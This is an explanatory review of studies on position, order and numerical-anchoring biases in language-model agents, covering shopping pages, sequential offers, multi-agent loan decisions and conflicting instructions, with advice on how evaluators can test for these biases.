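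The same position effect looks smaller when measured in rating stars. GPT-4.1 is so sensitive to ratings that about a quarter of a star offsets the difference between the top-left and bottom-right slots. For Claude, about 0.4 of a star offsets the difference between its best and worst slots. Position will seldom change the choice if the products on a page have very different ratings, but on many real pages most products have between four and five stars, and small differences are common.

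Shops often sell prominent slots as advertising, but the agents were less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" badge. The ACES coefficients imply that an advertisement that moves a product from the bottom row to the top and adds the badge would still roughly triple its odds of being chosen by Claude and double them for GPT-4.1. For Gemini, the odds would rise by only 8%, because the penalty for the badge cancels most of the benefit of the better row.

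### The same bias can look large or small

Allouah and colleagues also tested models on pages where one product was clearly the right choice. In some tests, the prompt stated a budget, colour or brand that only one product matched. The newest models in the study almost never made a mistake, which agrees with the result for the 15 tools.

Other tests used listings that were identical except that one was cheaper or had a higher rating, and the prompt didn't say what to look for. Older models often missed a 1% discount. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a more expensive listing in over 63% of trials and GPT-4o in over 25%. When one listing was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest, GPT-4o missed it in 71.7% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7% and GPT-4.1 in about 15%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash never missed it. An agent choosing at random would miss it in 87.5% of trials. Larger differences in price or rating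 reduced the errors considerably.

The logit model underestimates how often the agent picks the better product in these tests. GPT-4.1's coefficients predict that a product with a 0.1-star advantage in a randomly chosen slot would win only about 23% of the time, but it won about 85% of the time. The coefficients come from pages on which products differed in many ways, so other differences could easily outweigh a small difference in rating. In these tests the products were otherwise identical, so the rating difference stood out.

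The same caveat applies to the 37% share for GPT-4.1's favourite slot. A statistical model fitted to choices among differing products predicted that share for identical ones, so the real share could be much higher or lower.

The price difference that a position can offset also depends on the comparison, and it can be large when the agent has many other things to consider. In the two-product test by Buecheler and colleagues, a price premium of 3.2% or less was enough to cancel the advantage of the first position for the models most sensitive to price. In ACES, the top row made up for a doubled price for two of the three models. The studies used different models, which may account for some of the gap. But the products in the two-product test also differed only in price, while an agent in ACES had to weigh brands, ratings and reviews as well.

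Buecheler and colleagues used their method mainly to measure how large a price increase would offset a sentence that a seller can add, such as "Recommended by audio experts." At equal prices, products with any of six such sentences were chosen in at least 95% of trials, so the shares hardly differed between sentences. The price increases needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

### How stable the preferred position is

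A model update can change which position an agent favours, even if the shop stays the same. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row. Blankenstein and colleagues saw unusually wide variation between runs of DeepSeek and found that the provider had updated the model without notice partway through the experiment. They discarded those results and ran DeepSeek again. Evaluators should therefore repeat tests for position bias after a model is updated.

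The position an agent favours can also change with the format in which it sees the products. Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiment with a plain text list instead of the screenshot, similar to what an agent would receive from a shop's programming interface. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both favoured the first product in the list, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Position effects therefore don't come only from how models process images. Claude had favoured the middle columns in the screenshot, so its result for one format would have been a poor guide to the other.

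Telling the agent to ignore position didn't help much in either format, and products near the top of the page or list kept their advantage. Telling it to ignore position and prioritize price made it much more sensitive to price and less influenced by an "Overall Pick" badge, but some position bias remained. An instruction can change which attributes the agent considers, but position may affect its choice without appearing in its reasoning, which would make the bias hard for the agent to correct.

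In a later poster, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues extended ACES to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They again found that position effects differed between models, so no ranking of slots applies to all of them. Because the poster gives no coefficients, it is unclear whether the effects became smaller. There is no reason to assume that the shares in the table above apply to newer models from the same companies, since a single update reversed Gemini's preference.

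### Looking at a product and choosing it

The agents in ACES could see everything they needed on one page. In a real shop, an agent often sees a list of results first and opens some of them for details. Position can then affect which products it opens, which of those it buys, or both.

Suppose an agent opens a listing near the bottom of the page in 50% of sessions and buys the product in 20% of those sessions, so the product sells in 10% of all sessions. If moving the listing to the top raises that 50% to 90%, and the agent judges the product as before, sales rise to 18%. A test that recorded only purchases would show a large position effect, even though the agent compared the products it opened without bias. Making the agent open every listing would remove this effect, but it wouldn't help an agent that already opens every listing and then favours the first one.

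Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, separated the two stages. They ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models at different levels of reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model writes before it acts, and compared the results with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more extensively than people did. Overall, both agents and people were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, but the effect was smaller for agents. People inspected listings less as rank got worse, while agents were least likely to inspect those in the middle, which resembles the U-shaped curve from tests of document retrieval.

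At the choice stage, position effects occurred mainly at low reasoning effort. Higher effort reduced the penalty for listings in the middle in every model that had one. Wadi and Ma conclude that when an agent does the searching, a listing's displayed attributes may matter more than its position.

Wadi and Ma's result is compatible with the large effects in ACES. The ACES agents had to explain their choices, so a brief explanation evidently isn't enough to remove position bias, but a model that reasons for longer may compare the products more thoroughly. Their conclusion depends on the effort setting. An agent that runs at low effort to save time and money could still have a substantial position bias, so an evaluator should test it at the setting it will use in deployment.

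*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion, that agents are far more sensitive than people to order, ratings, prices and persuasive messages. The researchers built ABxLab, which changes prices, ratings and persuasive messages on shopping pages before an agent sees them. According to MIT Media Lab, order and these other signals strongly determined the choices of 17 agents in over 80,000 experiments.

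The two studies may have measured different stages of choosing. A person scrolling through a long list has to spend time on each product and may stop early, which gives highly ranked products a large advantage in field data. An agent can read a whole page quickly, so it should depend less on rank when deciding what to inspect. Once both have seen the products, the agent may still be easier to sway. Anyone who says that agents are more or less biased than people therefore has to specify whether the bias is in deciding what to inspect or in choosing among the products inspected.

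### Checking position before measuring preferences

Many evaluations of shopping agents test what the agent prefers, such as cheap products or well-known brands. Position bias can make the results meaningless. If an agent always books the first hotel listed and the evaluator lists each hotel first equally often, the average price of its bookings will equal the average price of all the hotels, which could be mistaken for a preference for mid-priced hotels.

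*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tests for position bias before estimating a model's preferences. The benchmark has 3,600 booking tasks with two or three hotels each, based on 179 real hotels in New York. Each hotel has a price, a star rating, a review score and other details. Kireyev gives the model every task in two orders and computes how often it picks whichever of two reference hotels came earlier in the list. If this rate is above 85% or below 15%, Kireyev doesn't estimate the model's preferences.

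Five of the 28 models failed. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B picked the earlier hotel in 88.2% of cases. Three smaller models (Qwen3 0.6B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 1B) did so in at least 98.5%.

Llama 3.1 8B also took the first product about 97% of the time in Buecheler and colleagues' tests, where the products were matched. The hotels in a task weren't always close matches. One task offered a three-star hotel for $148 and a four-star hotel for $281, so the model's bias is evidently strong enough to decide choices that aren't near-ties. Small size alone doesn't explain the failures, because Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B passed.

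Kireyev says that whoever controls the listing order controls 88 to 100% of these models' bookings. This slightly overstates the effect for the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models. In a choice between two hotels, a hotel would get 88% of the bookings if listed first, but it would still get 12% if listed second. Moving it from second to first would therefore raise its share by about 76 percentage points.

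For the other 23 models, Kireyev fitted a logit model with a term for being listed first, to separate the effect of that position from the effects of the hotels themselves. The models' preferences varied widely. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked hotels at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

Order could still have a large effect on a model that passed the test. Among the models that passed, the highest rate of choosing the first hotel was 80.7%. If every task had two hotels, that model chose whichever hotel was listed first, in both orders, in at least 61% of tasks. The additional term can correct for a constant position bias, but the estimates would then depend mainly on the minority of tasks in which the model's choice depended on the hotels rather than their order, as with any average over balanced orders.

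A rate of exactly 50% doesn't rule out order bias either, because opposite biases in different tasks can cancel out. A stricter test would count the tasks in which the model booked the same hotel in both orders. *PriceBench* already runs every task in two orders, so this test requires no new bookings, although repeating one of the orders would show how much of the inconsistency is noise.

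## When offers, results and other agents' messages arrive in sequence

An agent that asks three plumbers for quotes may get the first reply after two seconds and the third after ten, so it can pay the first plumber before the other quotes arrive. A model choosing from a list of tools or products has every item in its context, but when items arrive in sequence, their order can determine which ones it reads at all.

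The agent's own writing also affects how it reads later offers. If it notes after the first quote that the price looks fair, the model reads the second quote with that conclusion already in its context. The same happens when several agents work in turn and each reads what the earlier ones decided. Reordering a sequence can therefore change what the context contains as well as how it is arranged.

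### The first proposal in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested for order effects in both a list and a sequence within the same simulated market. Each customer and each business has its own agent. The customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them and pays. The business's agent answers questions and sends order proposals, which list items and prices. A typical customer wants crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

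The customer's agent has to find a business that meets every requirement at the lowest price. It also knows the average total price of the items. Bansal and colleagues score each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They set the value to twice the items' average price, so a suitable meal at the average price earns a positive score and an unsuitable one loses the whole price.

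One test for order effects varied the positions of three identical businesses in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each position about equally often. Qwen3 4B, a much smaller model, chose the third-listed business 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% of the time for contractors.

The order in which proposals arrived had a far larger effect. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first proposal in 60 to 100% of cases and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that responds first. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives these shares:

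| Model | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 80.0% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

A sixth model, Qwen3 14B, has zeros in all three columns. It often failed to complete a payment at all.

Every share in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 choices per model. That is enough to establish the direction of the effect but not its size. An agent choosing at random would take the first proposal 12 or more times out of 15 in fewer than one set of trials in a thousand. But Sonnet 4.5's ratio of 14 comes from 14 choices of the first proposal and one of the third, and if one of those 14 choices had gone to the third proposal instead, the ratio would have been 6.5. GPT-4.1's ratio in the contractor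 market was 4.5, well below the 10- to 30-fold range, because it took the first proposal in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%.

The even spread over the search list is less certain. If that test was equally small, a model with a 50% chance of choosing the first-listed business each time would still choose it five times or fewer in about 15% of tests. The contrast between list and sequence is real, but the list result doesn't rule out a moderate position bias.

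### Is taking the first offer a bias?

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents were "satisficing", or settling for the first acceptable option, rather than comparing options. They call the pattern a bias and suggest that it may come from a deeper limitation in how language models handle decisions over time. But settling for an acceptable offer can be the right policy if waiting gains little.

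*BEACON* (2025) sets out the classical model of this problem, in which each further offer has a fixed cost and the searcher can stop at any time. For an agent that wants a low price, the best policy is to accept any quote at or below a threshold *r*, where

expected value of max(*r* − next quote, 0) = cost of waiting for it.

Suppose quotes are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10 and $14, and the agent has one for $12. The next quote has a 50% chance of being cheaper, by $1 on average, so waiting for it saves an expected 50 cents. If waiting for each quote costs 12.5 cents, the agent should keep waiting until it has one for $11 or less. At $11, the next quote has a 25% chance of being cheaper, by 50 cents on average, so the expected saving is 12.5 cents, the same as the cost of waiting.

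Another quote saves nothing when the businesses are identical. *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) points out that a searcher is indifferent between stopping and continuing when the best offer so far exactly equals the threshold for the remaining options. An agent that knew the three businesses were identical could therefore take the first proposal every time without making a mistake.

But the agents may not have known this, and their instructions were to get the lowest price. Waiting also doesn't lower the score under the scoring formula. An agent that followed the instructions closely would have collected all three proposals before paying, so paying early was a fault by that standard, even though it did no harm here.

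The shares don't show that the agents paid early. Bansal and colleagues infer from a share of 100% that an agent never waited to compare proposals, but an agent that waited for all three and then always took the top one would produce the same share. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs a log of which proposals had arrived when the agent paid.

The same paper contains some evidence that the agents can compare businesses. In another experiment, each customer's agent started with the three businesses that best matched the request, which charged different prices. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total score and did better than a random choice among businesses that met every requirement. An agent that paid the first suitable business to respond would only have matched the random choice on average, assuming response speed was unrelated to price. The agents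 may have compared prices in messages before they asked for formal proposals.

A direct test would vary when the agent is able to pay and whether waiting is worthwhile:

| Setup | Agent that favours the first place | Agent that stops too early | Agent that searches well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical proposals, with payment blocked until all three arrive | Takes the first | Favours none | Favours none |
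| A later proposal is clearly cheaper, and the prompt says that three will come and waiting is free | Often takes the first | Takes the first | Takes the cheapest |

In the first setup, the agent can't stop early, so a preference for the first proposal must be position bias. An agent that passes this setup but fails the second compares offers adequately but doesn't wait for them. The evaluator should then raise the stated cost of waiting until it exceeds the likely saving. This distinguishes agents that search well, which will start to accept the first proposal, from those that always wait for every offer. The businesses should also take turns responding first to counterbalance the test.

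### Settling early when waiting would pay

Two studies of bargaining suggest that stopping early is a real weakness. *PrefBench* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus as sellers in 7,500 negotiations in which they didn't know how much the buyer would pay. The prompt stated how many turns were left and instructed the models not to aim only for immediate acceptance. They still ended 98.8%, 100% and 99.9% of the negotiations in the first round, respectively. More than 99% of the negotiations produced a deal, but the models' average profit was far below that of a simple rule for making concessions.

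These negotiations had no rival proposals, so a preference for the first of several can't explain the result. The models were also told they had time left. Telling an agent that it can wait may therefore not be enough to make it wait.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller's agent with three possible buyers, who opened with similar bids of $9.00 to $10.50. An untrained agent immediately pursued the buyer who had bid $10.50 and ignored the other two. That buyer could pay up to $25.40, while one of the others could pay $40.11. After reinforcement learning on such negotiations, the agent spent its first three turns quoting the list price of $34.99 to each buyer in turn. This is a single illustrative case, but it suggests that training can change when an agent stops. It also shows an agent settling on the best early signal rather than on whichever offer came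 first. (Anchoring on an opening price is a separate effect.)

Early acceptance could do more damage when many of the available businesses are unsuitable. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100, total customer utility fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses, received poor proposals early and accepted them. But the longer lists also filled the context with irrelevant text, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Repeating it with payment blocked until every contacted business had replied would show how much of the loss came from accepting too soon.

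### Four roles deciding in a chain

When agents work in turn, each one's conclusion becomes part of the next one's context. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this with loan applications. They combined 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes into 5,760 invented applications. Four copies of the same model, acting as a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager, judged each application. Each role read the application and everything the earlier roles had written, and the last one made the binding decision.

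Four roles can stand in 24 orders. Bajaj and colleagues ran all of them for two Llama models and eight for Qwen 2.5 72B:

| Model | Orders run | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Standard deviation across orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 97.8% | 19.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 6.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 8.4 points |

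The order of the roles decided the outcome of at least 3,500 applications for the small model and at least 1,250 for Llama 70B. The paper isn't consistent about the exact figures. It also gives the small model's highest rate as 95.4%, and its main text puts the spread for 70-billion-parameter models at 14 points instead of about 22, but the effect is large in every version.

Reordering the roles changes who makes the final decision as well as the order of information. Bajaj and colleagues report that approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. If final authority were the main cause of the order effect, approvals should have been lowest with the risk manager last. The first opinion therefore seems to have carried more weight than the final say.

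They attribute this to an information cascade, in which later agents follow earlier ones instead of judging for themselves. Agents using the larger models agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an error. Agents using the small model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors.

Four copies of one model might reach the same decision independently, so high agreement alone doesn't prove a cascade. We would also need to know how often the four roles agree when none of them can read the others, and that comparison is missing. Bajaj and colleagues say the roles' approval rates were much closer together when each acted alone, which would support their explanation. But this is hard to reconcile with near-total agreement. The first agent in a chain reads only the application, as it would alone. If later agents almost never depart from its decision,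 the chain's approval rate must be almost the same as the first role's rate alone. A 22-point spread between chains would then require a similar spread between the roles acting alone.

The results also don't support the paper's claim that larger models make the problem worse. Agents built on larger models agreed with each other more, but order affected the outcome less, with the difference between the best and worst orders falling by about two thirds.

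Bajaj and colleagues also had the four roles decide independently and passed their decisions to a fifth agent acting as judge. With the small model, this system approved 98.3% of applications, including about 95% of those with low credit scores. With Llama 70B, it approved 81.7%, close to the average for the chains, and still separated weaker applicants from stronger ones. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that independent voting removes the order effect entirely. It does stop the roles from influencing one another, but the judge still reads the four opinions in some order, and they tested only one version of this system with each model. To check the claim, an evaluator would need to shuffle the opinions before the judge reads them.

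In tests of an agent chain, the first agent's decisions are the most useful data to save, because comparing them with the final decisions shows how often later agents changed the first agent's choice. Running each role alone on the same cases then shows whether later agents agreed because earlier agents persuaded them or because they would have decided the same way on their own.

### Evidence that arrives piece by piece

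Even a single agent that reads everything can reach a different conclusion when the evidence comes in a different order. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) had language models estimate an unknown function while data points arrived one at a time. It compared them with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model, given the same points. A Gaussian process's final estimate depends only on which points it has received, but the language models' final estimates also depended on the order. The order also affected when their confidence was lowest, including in sequences where one point contradicted the rest.

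Models can also favour recent items. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) gave GPT and Gemini models repeated choices between options and showed them the payoffs after each choice. In the tasks without rare events, the models' choices followed the latest payoff and bore little relation to earlier payoffs, while people drew on a longer stretch of experience. In one task, two rounds after the better option had paid more, the models chose it only 50 to 55% of the time.

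The difference from the marketplace probably arises because an agent there can end the task after the first offer, before later ones can influence it. When the task continues regardless, the latest result can have the most influence. An evaluator who tests only one of these situations could wrongly conclude that a model always favours early items, or always favours late ones.

It may also matter when the model learns the question. Research on people has found both primacy and recency effects in judgments based on a series of evidence. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the classic work on this is by the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn. Which effect appears can depend on whether someone updates a belief as the evidence arrives or only at the end.

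In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, presented at a 2026 ICLR workshop, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths tested whether position bias in models also depends on when the question is asked. They found that the timing of the question gave models and people opposite biases, and that newer models were more biased than their predecessors. Human experiments are therefore a poor guide to where to put important evidence in a prompt.

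Causal attention is one reason timing could matter to a model. As with the passage and options in Ok and Lee's experiment, the model can process the evidence in light of the question only if the question comes first. This doesn't predict whether early or late evidence will count for more. An evaluator should shuffle the evidence while keeping the question either before or after it, then repeat the test with the question in the other position.

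*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests the effect of position by placing the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or last among ten items and filling the other places with the same neutral text in the same order. The model states how strongly it believes a claim, which the study expresses in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so 10 decibans means odds of 10 to 1. The score is the model's belief when the evidence comes first minus the average for the three later places, so a model that ignores order would score zero. Because only one item carries information, neighbouring evidence can't explain a difference in belief.

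Vashagh (2026) found in *ChronosAttack* that rearranging the same tool results could change a model's final decision even when the model received them all at once, and that the size of the change depended heavily on the model.

### Two instructions of equal authority

Order mattered much less, on average, when models received two conflicting instructions together. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models prompts that assigned two opposing roles, such as buyer and seller, with no rule for which should take priority. They tested eight role pairs in both orders. Another model scored each answer from −2 (fully in line with the first role in the researchers' own listing) to +2 (fully in line with the other).

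Among answers that leaned either way, only 52.5% favoured the role the prompt named first. Swapping the order of the roles moved the average score by 0.105 points on the four-point range. It also hardly changed how often the models took a side, compromised or presented the two views separately (total variation distance 0.04).

This average combines larger effects in opposite directions. For the buyer and seller, the score was −0.99 with the buyer first and −0.17 with the seller first, so naming the seller first removed most of the lean towards the buyer. Whichever of the risk-taker and the risk-avoider was named first also gained, by 0.64 points. With the conservative and the progressive, the role named second gained instead, by 0.32 points. Four of the eight pairs shifted towards the role named first and four towards the role named second. The average size of the shift, ignoring direction,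 was 0.34 points, about three times the pooled figure.

| Pair | Score, first role named first | Score, first role named second | Role that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, seller | −0.99 | −0.17 | Named first |
| Risk-taker, risk-avoider | −0.55 | 0.09 | Named first |
| Conservative, progressive | 0.34 | 0.02 | Named second |
| Duty-based, utilitarian | −0.25 | −0.55 | Named second |

The size of the order effect also depended on the prompt's wording. Swapping the order of the two roles moved the average by 0.30 points when the prompt said "you are both" one and the other, but by only 0.03 when it described each role under its own heading phrase ("As a buyer", "As a seller").

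Lee and colleagues' result is good evidence against a general rule that the first instruction wins, but weaker evidence that order doesn't matter for any particular pair of instructions. The setting also differs from the marketplace in an important way, because the models had both instructions before they wrote anything and couldn't act on the first one alone.

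## Numerical anchors and first offers

Suppose an agent has to estimate a fair fee for repairing a roof, and its context mentions 6,000 euros. Whether the figure comes from a neighbour's bill, a contractor's quote or an unrelated invoice, it could anchor the agent's estimate. Shuffling the documents wouldn't remove this bias, because it would come from the figure itself rather than its position, and the figure stays in the context in every order.

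*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) uses "anchoring" differently, to mean sensitivity to whichever document comes first on a page of search results. That is a primacy effect, and the right test for it is to reorder the results, whereas a test for numerical anchoring has to change the number.

### Crossing the number with its place

An anchor's place may still affect how strongly it pulls, so a full test varies both. The evaluator writes one sentence with a high number, a low number or no number, and puts it either near the start of the context or just before the request. Everything else stays the same. For the roof, the six conditions might give these average estimates, in euros:

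| Sentence | Near the start | Just before the request |
|---|---|---|
| High number (6,000) | 4,300 | 4,800 |
| No number | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Low number (2,000) | 3,800 | 3,400 |

The anchoring index is the difference between the estimates with the high and low anchors, divided by the difference between the anchors themselves. It is 0 if the agent ignores the anchor and 1 if its estimate moves one for one with the anchor. Here it is 500/4,000 = 0.125 with the anchor near the start and 1,400/4,000 = 0.35 with the anchor just before the request. The order effect is the difference, 0.225. Averaging the estimates from both positions gives 4,550 with the high anchor, which is still 550 too high, so balancing the positions doesn't remove the anchor's effect.

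The row without a number is the baseline for measuring how far each anchor shifts the answer. It also shows whether moving the sentence matters even when it contains no number. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used a stricter control in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They replaced the number with a string of X's of the same token length, so the rest of the prompt stayed in the same position.

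An evaluator can test whether the first or the last of several numbers influences a model's estimate more by including both anchors and swapping them. Both anchors are present each time, so any change in the estimate is an order effect.

The way a prompt introduces the anchor can also matter. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes 2,430 versions of one anchoring test, which differed in the model, the system prompt, how far away the anchor was, how it was presented, the question and the treatment of outliers. The paper shows that such choices can lead researchers to different conclusions, so an evaluator should settle them before seeing results.

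### When a number carries information

Moving towards a number is an error only if the number has no bearing on the answer. If two estimates have independent errors, the best weight for the second is

*w* = (error variance of the first) / (sum of both error variances).

If the agent's own estimates of the right fee are typically off by 500 euros, and a neighbour's bill typically differs from the right fee by 1,000 euros, the agent should give the bill a weight of 250,000/1,250,000 = 0.2. An anchoring index of 0.2 would then be correct for the bill. The correct index for a lottery number is zero.

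Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, set out a way to separate the two cases. The same numbers appear either as the output of a random-number generator or as figures from a reliable reference source. The high anchor is 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor is the true value divided by 1.5. Because the quantities differ greatly in size, Jhang computes the index from logarithms:

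index = ln(estimate with high anchor / estimate with low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor).

Suppose the true value is 900, so the anchors are 1,350 and 600. If a model estimates 1,000 and 900 when the anchors are presented as random numbers, its index is 0.13. If it estimates 1,200 and 750 when the same numbers come from the reliable source, its index is 0.58. The difference, 0.45, measures how well the model distinguishes the sources. A difference of zero isn't always a failure, because a model that can answer accurately without the anchors can sensibly ignore both sources.

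Whether a model follows a numerical anchor can depend on whether it already knows the answer. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on general-knowledge quantities and on quantities for invented commodities. The anchoring index was exactly zero for the real facts and nearly 1 for the invented ones, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. Bose points out that the anchor was the only signal available for an invented quantity, so following it may have been rational. Researchers who test only familiar facts can therefore miss anchoring, and if they test only unknowable quantities, they can mistake reasonable guessing for bias.

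### How strongly anchors pull on estimates

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of models. DeepSeek-R1 generated candidate questions, and people selected 100 whose answers models were unlikely to know. In 60 of them, the model first chooses whether the answer is higher or lower than an anchor (such as 2,500 for the number of fjords in Norway) and then gives an estimate. The other 40 open with an irrelevant sentence, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" in a question about the weight of a pelican.

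The researchers asked each question about 100 times per condition. They counted a higher-or-lower question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index exceeded 0.4. For irrelevant numbers, the average change in the answer had to exceed 20%. The table shows the share of anchored questions for five of the 11 models.

| Model | Higher-or-lower questions | Irrelevant numbers | All questions |
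|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The stronger models were mostly unaffected by slot-machine numbers, but their answers still followed the comparison figure on about a third of questions. This may sometimes be sensible, since someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords may have a reason for choosing that number. The results for irrelevant numbers are clearer evidence of error, although the measure used would also count answers that moved away from the anchor.

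Huang and colleagues then compared ways of reducing the effect in two small models:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, questions anchored | Qwen2.5 7B, questions anchored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Prompt to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Relevant background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Second turn to improve the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
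| Contrasting an early layer with the last (better version) | 37.5% | 38.0% |
| Setting a standard first, then answering | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Only the last method greatly reduced anchoring on higher-or-lower questions, and only for Llama. In this method, the model first writes down its own standard for judging the answer, then uses it. Anchoring on these questions fell from 38.3% to 19.0% in Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% in Qwen. But anchoring on irrelevant numbers rose from 29.0% to 33.3% in Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% in Qwen, so an evaluator who tested only one kind of anchor would reach the wrong conclusion about the method.

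Written answers can hide smaller shifts. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured the probability that a model assigns to each answer from 0% to 100%, then calculated the model's average answer from these probabilities. It tested six small, old open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. The models were shown the number 10 or 65, then answered questions modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's, such as what percentage of United Nations members are Asian countries.

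The models' estimates typically shifted by 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 for people in the original experiment. Dividing by the 55 points between the anchors gives indices of 0.13 for the models and 0.36 for people. This comparison is rough because the human figure comes from one question and the models' from five others. Estimates still mostly rose with the anchor when Valencia-Clavijo used other pairs 55 points apart, up to 35 and 90, so the effect wasn't specific to the original pair.

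Valencia-Clavijo also removed parts of the prompt in all 16 possible combinations to measure how much the anchor contributed to each answer's probability. In GPT-Neo 125M, the higher anchor usually raised the estimate but contributed less on average than the lower one. Both can be true because the contribution is averaged over all 101 answers, so it can fall even when high answers become more likely relative to low ones.

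### Where anchoring arises in the network

Huang and colleagues traced the anchoring effect in Llama 3.1 8B on ten questions by restoring the internal states of individual tokens. The anchor's tokens affected the answer only through layers in the first half of the network. This suggests that anchoring is shallow and happens while the model is still processing the meaning of the words.

Owusu and colleagues found that the strength of anchoring differs between models. They gave 7- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models 100 questions with nine numerical options each. A sentence about a slot machine, containing a low or high number, preceded each question. They averaged the answers over 20 random orders of the options so that a preference for a letter or position wouldn't be mistaken for anchoring. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the low anchor moved the average answer down by 14%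 of the range of options and the high anchor moved it up by 20%. In the untuned Llama model, the shifts were only about 4% each way.

To locate the effect, the researchers ran the prompt without an anchor and kept the activity of a chosen part of the network. They replaced all other activity with activity from the anchored run, then measured how much of the original preference for the correct answer remained. Averaged over selections of different sizes, selected connections between components recovered at least 91% of the difference between the two runs, while selected individual components recovered at most about 71% under the same scoring method. Anchoring therefore seems to depend more on pathways through the network than on a few biased components.

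Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their most important connections, and a pathway found with one worked almost as well for the other. The pathways were mostly in early layers in Llama, as in the earlier study, but in middle and late layers in Qwen. Instruction tuning also changed which connections mattered most. A fix to one model's internals may therefore fail in another model, or in the same model after further training.

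The number of options affects whether a test can detect anchoring. The instruction-tuned Qwen model moved in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of questions when it had nine options, but on only 2% when it had two. A test in which an agent can only accept or reject an offer could therefore miss an effect that would appear if the agent had to name a price.

All three of these studies put the anchor before the final question, so they don't show how much its place matters.

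### Longer reasoning and the exception for anchoring

In Huang and colleagues' table, the two reasoning models had the lowest overall rates, but GPT-4o was only a few points higher and most of the other models were much smaller. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested reasoning itself by comparing reasoning models with matched counterparts from four families. For GPT-5.1, the counterpart was the same model with thinking off.

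The test had 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases known in people. Each scenario had a neutral version and one with a manipulation, such as an irrelevant number, and the model answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options. The bias score is the change in the average answer between versions, divided by the length of the scale. It is positive if the average moved in the same direction as people's answers do and negative if it moved the opposite way.

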